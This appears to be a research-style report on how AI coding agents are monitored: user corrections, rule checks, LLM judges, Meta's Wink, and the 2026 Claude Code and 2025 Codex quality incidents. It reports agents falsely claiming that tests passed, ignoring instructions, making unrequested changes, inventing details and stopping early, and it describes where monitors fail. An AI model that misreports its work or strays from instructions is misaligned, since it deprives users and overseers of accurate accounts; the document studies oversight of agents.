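An automated monitor checks the agent's actions and messages, so it can find failures that no user mentions, such as a false report of success. It can also act in the middle of a turn, without waiting for the user to object. But it has to infer what the user wanted, and one correction can reveal more about that than the whole record of the agent's work.

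### Rules on the agent's actions

The monitors that use the least computing power apply fixed rules to the log of an agent's actions. A rule can flag an agent that makes the same call three times in a row, keeps getting the same error, or edits a file it has never opened. These checks need so little computing power that they can run on the user's own computer.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAAF*, a system for repairing agents, combine three such signs into one score:

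score = 0.5 × errors + 0.3 × repeats + 0.2 × empty

"Errors" is the share of tool results that contain an explicit error, "repeats" is the share of calls that are repeats, and "empty" marks an empty reply. An agent with errors in 4 of 10 results, 3 repeated calls out of 10 and a reply that isn't empty would score 0.29.

Rules miss many failures. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) tested rules alone on two sets of failed runs. The rules flagged 25 of 44 runs in one set (57%) and 9 of 29 in the other (31%), and every version that used a language model flagged more. Since all the runs had failed, the test doesn't measure how often the rules would flag successful runs. They could do so often, because Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals about as frequently in successful command-line runs as in failed ones.

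In the web-shop session, these rules would probably have flagged nothing in turn 3. The agent's commands worked, it didn't repeat itself, and the endless scrolling did what the agent intended.

Rules are more useful for limiting waste. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) applied them to groups of agents working together, where loops were a common problem. In failed runs that triggered a warning, 47% to 64% of the tokens, depending on task level, came after the first warning. Stopping at that warning would have saved those tokens, but it might also have ended some runs that would have succeeded.

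A monitor can also look for broader patterns in how an agent and its environment interact over many steps. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) tested this with five models on two sets of web tasks. The patterns often predicted failure about as well as signals from inside the model did, which helps companies that can't see inside the model they build on. But most of the labels for where a run went wrong came from a language model that had read the complete run.

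### Judges that read the transcript

An LLM judge rates a transcript against a list of criteria. In *AgentLens* (2026), a system for reviewing coding agents, judges assess whether the agent solved the task, followed the user's rules, avoided problems such as loops, used its tools well, and was pleasant to work with. One review showed that an agent had reported passing tests although the log contained failed checks.

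A poor rubric can make an automated judge almost useless. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. A program generated the test conversations, and people reviewed the full transcripts. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the judge had caught two of them. In another, they found 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the judge had caught none.

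The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The rubric had scores only for intent, personalisation and brand voice, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The final pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores, because it tested only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules.

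Many of the missed defects were visible only across several turns. A customer might ask for the total, ask two questions about caffeine and then confirm the order. A judge that scores only the last reply can't tell whether the agent placed the right order. Similarly, in the web-shop session, restoring the endless scrolling in turn 6 looks like a reasonable fix for a frozen page unless the judge evaluates it together with turn 4, in which the user asked for numbered pages.

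The information a judge is given can matter more than the choice of model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found this on seven benchmarks with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They also had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the constraints on those answers. The revised answers were worse than the originals on instruction following and question answering, and on instruction following each further round of revision made them worse. A monitor for coding agents should therefore see the user's standing instructions as well as the latest request.

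An automated judge can be very accurate when the session log contains the answer. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which splits an agent's report into claims and checks each one against the log of the preceding work. Using GPT-6 Astra, it achieved an F1 score of 93% on 419 reports from *SWE-chat*, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 80% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Few users would read the log closely enough to match FaithDetector's accuracy.

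Users have an advantage over automated monitors when the problem depends on what the user wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examined negative feedback from real chatbot conversations. The study first removed the roughly 50% that expressed only a personal wish a monitor could hardly have guessed, such as asking for a vegan recipe after requesting any pasta recipe. Two models then revised 1,000 of the criticised answers. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the feedback and 89% with it, while the smaller model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it.

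Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked at cases where only the revision based on feedback fixed the problem. A judge given the user's question but not the feedback chose this revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are uncertain because another language model labeled which revisions worked, and its agreement with a human was low (kappa 0.24). On errors that the researchers planted, the kappa was 0.81, and the judge chose the corrected answer in 55% and 81% of cases, respectively.

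### Wink: a monitor that steers the agent

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a monitor that Meta uses on its own coding agent. Thousands of its developers work with this agent in the editor Visual Studio Code to understand, write and review code, and the agent can use many of the company's internal tools.

The team first read hundreds of runs that developers had marked with "Dislike" and sorted the problems into three classes. In specification drift, the agent ignores an instruction or makes changes that nobody requested. In reasoning problems, it repeats similar actions without making progress. In tool call failures, it keeps using a tool incorrectly.

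The team then had language models look for each problem, with examples of real user complaints in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 did best. The team required a precision of at least 80%, but the paper doesn't report sensitivity, so it's unclear how many problems the classifiers miss. In about 43,000 runs from five weeks, the classifiers found at least one problem in 29%. Agents ignored instructions in 16% of runs, failed at tool calls in 14%, made unrequested changes in 7% and got into loops in 5%. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Sonnet 4.5 (13% against 19%) but got into loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

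During a run, Wink sends the record so far to a classifier every few steps while the agent keeps working, so the developer doesn't have to wait. If the classifier finds a problem, Wink adds a reminder to the agent's conversation, which the developer doesn't see, describing the problem and suggesting what to do instead. In one case, a developer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code by hand. After a reminder that named the tool and the setting, it ran the review as requested.

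For 15 days, Nanda and colleagues switched Wink on for half of the live traffic and off for the other half. With Wink on, 10,554 runs triggered a reminder. A language model read the 15 steps after the reminder and counted the agent as recovered if it had stopped misbehaving and was clearly making progress. By this measure, 91% of agents recovered in runs with one reminder and 79% in runs with several. Agents stuck in loops recovered most often after a single reminder (94%) but least often in runs with several (74%). The most common reason agents didn't recover was that they ignored the reminder (37%).

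The recovery rates probably overstate Wink's effect. In a manual check of a few dozen runs, 86% of the "recovered" verdicts were correct, which would reduce the 91% recovery rate to about 78% if all the other verdicts were right. Some agents would also have recovered without help, and some already had when the reminder arrived. An agent that stops looping may still not have done what the developer wanted.

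The comparison between the two halves of the traffic is better evidence, and it shows much smaller effects. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. Sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens, and developers intervened 4.2% less often per session. If reminders rescued about nine in ten troubled runs, and those runs caused most of the interventions, interventions should have fallen much more. Perhaps many agents would have recovered anyway, or developers mostly intervene for reasons that Wink doesn't detect. Some reminders also made the agent stop and ask the developer a question, which adds a turn.

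In a separate test, the classifiers found a problem in 18.6% of checks when Wink only observed and in 15.1% when it also sent reminders. The 8,032 checks came from 1,470 runs, and checks of the same run are likely to agree. Chance would produce a difference this large about 0.003% of the time if all the checks were independent, and about 8% of the time if checks of the same run always agreed.

Wink's failure classes come from runs that developers disliked, so Wink mainly looks for failures that users can notice. None of the classes covers insecure code or false reports of success.

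### Speed, cost and knowledge of the user's aims

Monitors can react much earlier than users. In a typical failed command-line run from Zhao and colleagues' study, the decisive error came at step 7 and the run ended after step 27. A monitor that checks every five steps could flag the error at step 10, if it recognised it. A user who waits for the result would see nothing until the run ended.

Frequent checks cost money. If a judge rereads the whole record every five steps, it reads a total of 275 steps during a 50-step run, 5.5 times the run's length. The evaluator in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* shortens the record of a finished run and calls a judge once. This is cheaper, but the verdict comes too late to help that run.

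| | User corrections | Rules on actions | LLM judge | Wink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | What the user wanted, once they object | Errors, repeats and skipped steps | Whatever is in the record it receives | The record of the run so far |
| Coverage | Failures that users notice and mention | Every session, but few kinds of failure | Every session, for failures in its rubric | Three classes of misbehaviour |
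| Detection delay | At least until the user objects, and several turns for a pattern | Almost none once a rule matches | A few steps if live, otherwise after the run | A few steps, plus the time the classifier needs |
| Cost | Low for interruptions, one model call per message for pushback | Very low | One or more model calls per run | Repeated model calls during each run |
| Privacy | Needs the user's messages | Can stay on the user's computer | Usually sends code and messages to a model | Sends the full record to a model |
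| Known accuracy | No live test | Flagged 31% and 57% of failed runs | From 0 of 23 defects to an F1 score of 93%, depending on task and design | Precision target of 80%, unknown sensitivity |

Corrections and monitors can make up for each other's weaknesses. In turn 4, the shop owner explained that she wanted numbered pages. From then on, a judge could have checked for them and caught the endless scrolling in turns 6 and 10 before she saw it. A single correction can therefore help a monitor long before enough accumulate to trigger an alarm.

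A combined monitor should treat a missing signal as unknown, not as a sign that the run is going well. Yuan and colleagues combined odd behaviour during a run, visible user feedback and disagreement between repeated runs. When they counted missing signals as zero, the probability that a failed run scored higher than a successful one fell from 56% to 45% (guessing would give 50%). Even 56% is low, so combining weak signals doesn't guarantee a useful monitor.

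### Judges that read the complaints

Comparing a correction alarm with an LLM judge is not a fully independent test if the judge reads the user's objections, because its verdict then partly depends on them. The detector in *TRACE*, for example, receives the user's follow-up messages, and its instructions list correction, repetition and negative sentiment as signs of dissatisfaction. The detector would tend to agree with a correction alarm even if users objected at random.

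Some of the largest datasets have the same problem. The data from Tang and colleagues counts a failure only if the user corrected it, and the success ratings in *SWE-chat* penalise repeated corrections.

Researchers could measure this effect by removing the user's messages and checking how the judge's verdicts change. No published study appears to have done this for judges of coding sessions. In the closest test, by Saito and colleagues on chatbot conversations, GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it saw only the user's message and 20.3% when it saw only the reply the user was reacting to. Guessing would score 17.8%, so most of the model's small advantage over guessing depended on the user's words. But the best model in the study did about equally well with either, so this result may not hold for other judges.

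FaithDetector's accuracy doesn't have this problem. The researchers withheld everything after each report, including any objection to it, and the human annotators also based their labels on the earlier record.

Removing every user message would also remove the requirements. Without the request for numbered pages, a judge has no reason to mark endless scrolling as a failure. A fairer test would give the judge three versions of each session: the original, one with the complaints rewritten as neutral requests, and one with only the first request and the agent's work. Researchers could then compare the verdicts with an independent outcome, such as whether the final code meets the requirements. If the judge were much less accurate on the version with neutral requests than on the original, that would show it had relied on the complaints to recognise failure.

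### Estimating what both miss

The overlap between two monitors can show roughly how many failures both of them miss. Suppose that corrections flag 200 true failures, a judge flags 500, and 100 of these are the same. The judge caught 100 of the 200 failures that users objected to, or half. If it also catches half of all the others, its 500 are half of the total:

total = 200 × 500 / 100 = 1,000

Together, the two flagged 200 + 500 − 100 = 600 different failures, so they missed about 400 of the estimated 1,000. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With these numbers, the estimated total could be off by about 120 in either direction from chance alone.

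The method assumes that the two monitors are independent, meaning that the judge is just as likely to catch a failure that users objected to as one they didn't. This is doubtful because some failures are easier for both monitors to catch. Suppose there are 600 failures that users can notice and 2,000 that they can't, such as insecure code. Users object to 200 of the noticeable ones. The judge catches half of the noticeable failures and a tenth of the others, or 500 in total, including 100 that users objected to. The counts are the same as before, but the true total is 2,600, and the two monitors missed 2,000 failures instead of 400.

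Estimating the two groups separately would give the right answer for the noticeable failures. For failures that users can't notice, the formula divides zero by zero because no user objected. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar limit on correcting a monitor's count for its known errors. If the monitor never flags anything, its count contains no information about the true number.

A judge that reads users' objections makes the problem worse. If reading them led it to find 180 of the 200 failures that users objected to, the estimated total would drop to 556, and the two monitors would seem to have missed only 36.

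Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If users mostly catch misread requests and the judge mostly catches false reports, few failures will appear on both lists. The two monitors in the first example could together have found every failure, which would make the true total 600 instead of the estimated 1,000.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model chose the corrected answer in 88% of cases when it could fix the error alone, but in 72% when it needed feedback. A second judge based on a similar model may therefore miss many of the same failures as the first.

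The formula also requires counts of true failures, so someone has to check the flags first. A human review of a random sample of unflagged sessions would give a more direct estimate of missed failures. If reviewers found failures in 10 of 200 unflagged sessions, they could estimate that about 5% of all unflagged sessions were failing. This estimate doesn't require the monitors to be independent.

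### Does acting on a flag help?

Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33% of their episodes. In 91.49% of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in another 5.52% the developer took over.

These numbers don't show how well pushback works, because the outcome of the other episodes is unknown. The data also exclude episodes in which an agent corrected a mistake before anyone objected. When the problem was a badly formed command, which usually produces an error message straight away, agents corrected themselves in about 20% of the resolved cases, compared with 3% overall.

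To learn whether a flag helps, researchers have to compare the same tasks with and without a response to it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Intervention Paradox*, using a small model that predicted failure. Given one failing and one successful example, the model rated the failing one as riskier in 94% of pairs. When the model predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning that failure was likely.

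An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Call the share of runs that fail without help *p*, the share of those that the intervention rescues *r*, and the share of good runs that it ruins *d*. The intervention raises the success rate only if:

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

On questions that require facts from several documents, three agents succeeded 57% to 70% of the time without intervention. No intervention raised these success rates, and one agent's fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. On simulated household tasks, where the agents usually failed, the best result was an increase from 5.8% to 8.6%. In a pilot on those tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so interventions could help only if more than 82% of runs failed, and about 89% did.

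Most coding sessions go well, which makes this condition hard to meet. If one session in eight is failing and an intervention rescues 30% of those, it must ruin fewer than 4.3% of the healthy ones to help overall. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot on about 50 tasks to estimate *r* and *d* before using a monitor live.

A vague warning may be part of the problem. Yuan and colleagues tested a system that chooses among five prepared changes to a customer-service agent, for example to its instructions or reference documents. The system had learned from earlier trials which changes help, and it fixed 63% of failed runs while breaking 3% of successful ones. Another version could detect failure but hadn't learned which changes help. It fixed only 4% of failed runs and broke 25% of successful ones. Rerunning the unchanged agent fixed 12% of failed runs.

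When users correct an agent, they often say what is wrong and what they want instead, which a bare failure score doesn't include. If an alarm leads to a new session or a handover to a person, the earlier corrections should carry over as requirements.

### Replaying sessions with simulated users

Researchers could test an alarm without risking real users' work by replaying recorded sessions with a new agent. The new agent may not make the mistakes that the old messages complain about, so the simulated users in *SWE-WhatIf* work from a list of the real user's requests and requirements instead of resending those messages. The list also records what led the user to raise or drop each request. After each of the new agent's turns, a language model checks the work against the list, updates the list, and writes the user's next message. The simulated user drops a request if the agent makes no progress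 on it for several turns.

To test an alarm, researchers could replay each session with two agents and instruct one of them to start repeating, from a chosen turn onward, the actions that the real user had objected to. Because they would know when the trouble began, they could measure how long the alarm took to detect it. Alarms in the other replay would count as false, provided that its agent had worked well. An automated monitor could run on the same replays for comparison.

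The instructions wouldn't always produce the intended difference. In the project's own test on 89 sessions, the agent that avoided those actions did better in 52 but worse in 23, so researchers would still have to check which replays had failed.

The simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that could cause false alarms. They may object too early and too often because they read every tool call and its result, while real users often skim. They sometimes ask for extra work or raise a request before the real user did. In a study with 16 developers who replayed their own sessions, three found that their simulated selves kept insisting on things they themselves would have let go. That habit would produce the runs of corrections that an alarm is meant to detect.

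The simulated messages scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones when the simulator wrote a single reply, and 45 when it wrote three in a row. The lower score is the relevant one because an alarm depends on sequences of replies. Every session in the test came from a user who had pushed back at least once, and the simulator treats whatever users didn't object to as accepted. The replays therefore can't show how an alarm would perform with users who tolerate bad work without objecting.

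Replays also bring back the circularity, because a simulated correction begins with a language model's verdict on the agent's work, so comparing simulated corrections with an LLM judge partly means comparing two LLM judges. Replays are therefore more useful for rejecting an alarm than for approving one. If an alarm misses failures even when the simulated user reads everything and objects readily, it will probably miss more with real users.

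## Have user complaints revealed a real decline in service?

User complaints have revealed a real decline in at least one case. For weeks in spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the agent had gotten worse, and on April 23 Anthropic confirmed that three of its own changes had degraded it. But the company credits reports that users sent deliberately, and it's unclear whether counting ordinary corrections would have revealed the problem.

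### Three overlapping changes

Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the problems users reported to three causes, all in the program around the model rather than in the model itself.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long thinking had made the program look frozen, and in internal tests medium effort had produced slightly worse work with much shorter waits. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, so it reversed the change on April 7.

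On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug that made the agent lose its earlier reasoning, and fixed it on April 10. On April 16, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but one test in a broader set then showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Each change affected different sessions at different times, so the complaints didn't fit one pattern. The lower effort setting and the bug overlapped from March 26 to April 7, when Anthropic restored high effort. The bug continued to affect users until April 10, and the length limit took effect on April 16.

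### How one pause degraded the rest of a session

Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it on every turn, along with the messages and the record of its actions. That reasoning includes why the model made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, so that the next request costs less. After an hour without activity the cache is gone, and the servers have to process the whole conversation again on the next request.

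To make that request cheaper, Anthropic wanted to remove old reasoning once, when the user came back, and then return to sending the full history. By mistake, the program kept removing reasoning, so every later request included only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the program treated this as a new turn, and the agent lost even the reasoning behind what it was doing.

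Suppose the web-shop agent had found that a time-zone setting made delivery dates a day early, and had corrected the dates in one file. After the pause, it could still see the edit but not the reason for it, so it might remove the edit as a mistake. Users described agents in this state as forgetful and repetitive, and said they chose odd tools.

The bug is a rare case of a failure regime with a known trigger. A single pause of more than an hour degraded the session until the user closed the program. After this sudden start, the session gradually got worse, because each turn added decisions whose reasons the agent then lost.

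How often users hit the bug depended on how often they returned to idle sessions. Someone who finished each session in one sitting would never have triggered it. In a blog post about the postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions that had been idle for an hour or more, and estimated spending more time prompting in such sessions than in recent ones.

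The bug also stopped the program from reusing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users used up their limits so fast. Counting cache misses in sessions resumed after a pause might therefore have exposed the bug without any user complaints.

### One engineer's logs

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group. According to VentureBeat (2026), Laurenzo filed it on GitHub on April 2 with an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. An engineer who posts as benvanik published the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text from benvanik's logs, which run from January 30 to April 1.

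User interruptions rose from 0.9 per 1,000 tool calls in early February to 11.4 in the last nine days. The share of prompts with signs of frustration rose from 5.8% before March 8 to 9.8% afterwards. With thousands of prompts, that change is far too large to be chance.

Other measures of the agent's behaviour don't depend on user objections. The agent read fewer files before each edit, edited more files that it hadn't recently opened, and contradicted itself more often in its output, with phrases such as "oh wait" and "actually".

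| Measure | Concerns | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | User | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Files read per edit | Agent | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | Agent | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-contradictions per 1,000 tool calls | Agent | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

Most of the drop in files the agent read per edit came in the middle period, when interruptions were still fairly rare. If that drop was an early sign of the decline, an automated monitor could have raised an alarm weeks before the user's behaviour changed much.

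Angry words were a weak signal even in this case. The analysis counted words such as "wrong", "broken" and "terrible" in the prompts. Calculated from the published totals, their rate rose 19% after March 8, from about 1.8 to 2.2 per 1,000 words, while interruptions at least tripled.

The logs come from one person, so differences between users can't explain the change, but benvanik's way of working also changed. In early March, benvanik went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. After March 8, benvanik gave this up and went back to supervising single sessions. Someone watching one agent closely will probably interrupt it more often per tool call than someone running ten, so closer supervision may explain part of the rise in interruptions.

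Another measure is hard to interpret. Benvanik wrote a script that detected when the agent tried to stop early, using phrases such as "should I continue?" or "known limitation", and made it carry on. The script caught 173 of these attempts between March 8 and 25 and none before. But benvanik added each phrase after an incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script didn't exist yet. The analysis proposes an automated monitor that would count such phrases across all users as an early warning. It also suggests counting user corrections such as "no, keep going".

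### What Anthropic disputed

According to the analysis, the decline came from shorter reasoning, which had shrunk by an estimated 67% by late February. Complaints began as Claude Code started to hide reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. According to VentureBeat, he pointed instead to the lower default effort and to a February 9 change that let the model decide how long to think.

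The timing doesn't fully support either side. The average number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, well before the first of the three changes in the postmortem. The February 9 change fits this timing better, but Anthropic doesn't list it among the causes. The type of work may also have mattered, since the average had already dropped from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 in the first week of February.

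InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms in the analysis closely match the three causes. That seems too generous, because the logs end on April 1 and so cover less than a week of the reasoning bug and none of the period of the length limit. They are good evidence that one engineer's sessions got worse, but much weaker evidence of what caused the decline.

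### Why Anthropic was slow to find the causes

Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but couldn't at first distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Its internal use and tests didn't reproduce the problems either. Many employees were using a different version from the public one. Even when they tested the public version, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

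Some of the public evidence was also wrong. On April 12, the operator of a benchmark called BridgeBench announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% accuracy. An outside researcher pointed out that the first result came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. The post still spread widely, and the service really had been declining at the time, for other reasons.

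Anthropic publicly rejected the broader accusations until shortly before the postmortem. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published a week before the postmortem, reports that the company acknowledged the lower effort setting but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason.

### Deliberate reports and passive counts

Anthropic writes that users made it possible to find and fix the problems by sending reports with the /feedback command or posting specific, reproducible examples online. A user who makes such a report has decided that something is wrong with the product, describes it, and usually identifies the session. Users address corrections to the agent instead, and may not suspect a problem with the product at all.

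In an exchange on the forum Hacker News, Cherny (posting as bcherny) read five transcripts that a user had submitted. Effort was set to high on every request, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. But the agent had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while its answers were correct in the turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of reasoning, but the user tried it and got similarly poor results. A correction rate from thousands of sessions could have shown that something was wrong, but not that the bad answers came from turns without reasoning.

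Deliberate reports have their own bias, because publicity produces more of them. After screenshots of Laurenzo's complaint spread on April 11, many people had a new reason to look for faults and report them. Passive counts depend less on publicity and include people who never file reports. But users who have read that an agent is getting worse may correct it more readily.

By the end of March, Claude Code was already scanning messages for angry words, which gave Anthropic a passive count. The postmortem doesn't mention this scan or any other count of corrections. They may not have helped, or Anthropic may just have chosen not to discuss them.

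Both kinds of evidence miss some of the harm. One user quoted by InfoQ said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but that in automated pipelines it stays "silent until 3 tasks downstream". Users who leave also stop making corrections, and Fortune (2026) reports that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions. If the most dissatisfied users leave first, the correction rate could even fall while the service gets worse.

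### Why the average hardly moves

A problem that affects few sessions is hard to see in a service-wide average. Suppose a bug affects 5% of sessions and raises their correction rate from 45% to 65%. If these sessions are as long as the others, the overall rate rises by one percentage point, which is 5% of the 20-point increase.

To tell a rate of *p*₁ in one period from a rate of *p*₂ in the next, a company needs roughly this many turns in each period:

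*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The constant 7.84 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 45% to 46%, *n* is about 39,000.

The formula assumes that turns are independent, but turns in the same session are alike because they share a user and a task. If each session has *m* turns and the correlation between two turns in a session is ρ, the company needs 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ times as many turns. With ten turns per session and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.8, so the company needs about 110,000 turns, or 11,000 sessions.

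A large company can collect that much data quickly; Anthropic's study of expertise used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The harder problem is that the average also moves by a point for harmless reasons. In *SWE-chat*, users push back on 74% of prompts about visual design. If the share of such prompts rose by 3.5 percentage points, replacing work with a 45% pushback rate, the overall rate would rise by a point even though the agent hadn't changed. More data makes that shift easier to detect but doesn't reveal its cause. This sort of variation may have hidden the first reports in March.

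### Splitting the data

The signal is much stronger if the company looks only at sessions a change could have affected. In the example, the rate in those sessions rises from 45% to 65%, and 93 turns per period are enough to detect the increase.

| Sessions compared | Correction rate | Turns needed in the group | Total traffic needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 45% to 46% | 39,000 | 39,000 |
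| The 10% that include all affected sessions | 45% to 55% | 390 | 3,900 |
| Only the affected 5% | 45% to 65% | 93 | 1,900 |

These figures again treat turns as independent. Even if half of the selected sessions are healthy, the split reduces the traffic needed by a factor of ten.

For the reasoning bug, the company should split the data by idle time, comparing the correction rate before and after the first pause of more than an hour in the same session. Both rates then come from the same user and usually the same task. People may correct more after a break even without the bug, perhaps because they come back with new requirements, so the company should check whether the difference between the two rates grew after March 26. A general change in the mix of users would have little effect on that comparison.

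Anthropic's *Changelog* lists each release's date and changes, and on any given day some people are still using an older version. Comparing corrections between old and new versions on the same day also helps because it removes differences due to the date, although people who update quickly may differ from those who don't. For the lower effort setting, the company could check whether corrections rose more among users who kept the default than among those who had chosen a setting themselves.

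The length limit would have been harder to isolate because it arrived on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Users of that model got both changes at once, and only people who stayed on older models got the new instruction alone. The effect was also probably small. If the agent failed in an extra 3% of turns and users corrected 75% of those instead of 45%, the correction rate would rise by only 0.9 points. Splitting the data by task might still help if the limit mostly harmed work that needs long explanations, but no split would help much in detecting a small decline that affects every session equally.

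A company that doesn't know the cause has to split its data many ways. With 100 groups and a 5% false alarm rate, about five would show a rise by chance even if nothing had changed. A stricter threshold can keep the chance of any false alarm among the 100 groups at about 5%, but each group then needs about 220 turns instead of 93.

### Complaints without a clear cause

OpenAI received a similar wave of complaints about Codex in autumn 2025, with a less clear result. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report by the Codex team, describes how complaints grew after a new model came out in mid-September, although the main product statistics showed nothing unusual. The team moved OpenAI's staff to the same setup as outside users and added a way to trace each feedback report to the hardware that had run the session. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

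The team also split its data as described above, but this time the outcome was whether users kept using Codex from hour to hour. It trained models to predict this from the program version, operating system, hardware, time of day and subscription type. The analysis gave some support to tests in which older hardware did slightly worse, and OpenAI removed that hardware.

Another bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if it had raised the correction rate in those sessions by 20 percentage points, the overall rate would have risen by only 0.05 points, and detecting that would take more than 15 million turns per period. But a single user who sees an English answer continue in Korean can report the bug immediately.

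Tibo and the team found no single large problem behind the complaints. They concluded that several small faults had combined with changes in how people used Codex. More people were also using it, which increases the number of complaints even when the rate stays the same.

OpenAI's investigation missed a regression, however. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch later traced it to a security change in how the program starts. The change shipped on October 1, and johnzfitch reported it with measurements on January 8, 2026. It came too late to have caused the first complaints in September, but it was in the product throughout the investigation. A company's failure to find a cause is therefore weak evidence that its users are mistaken.
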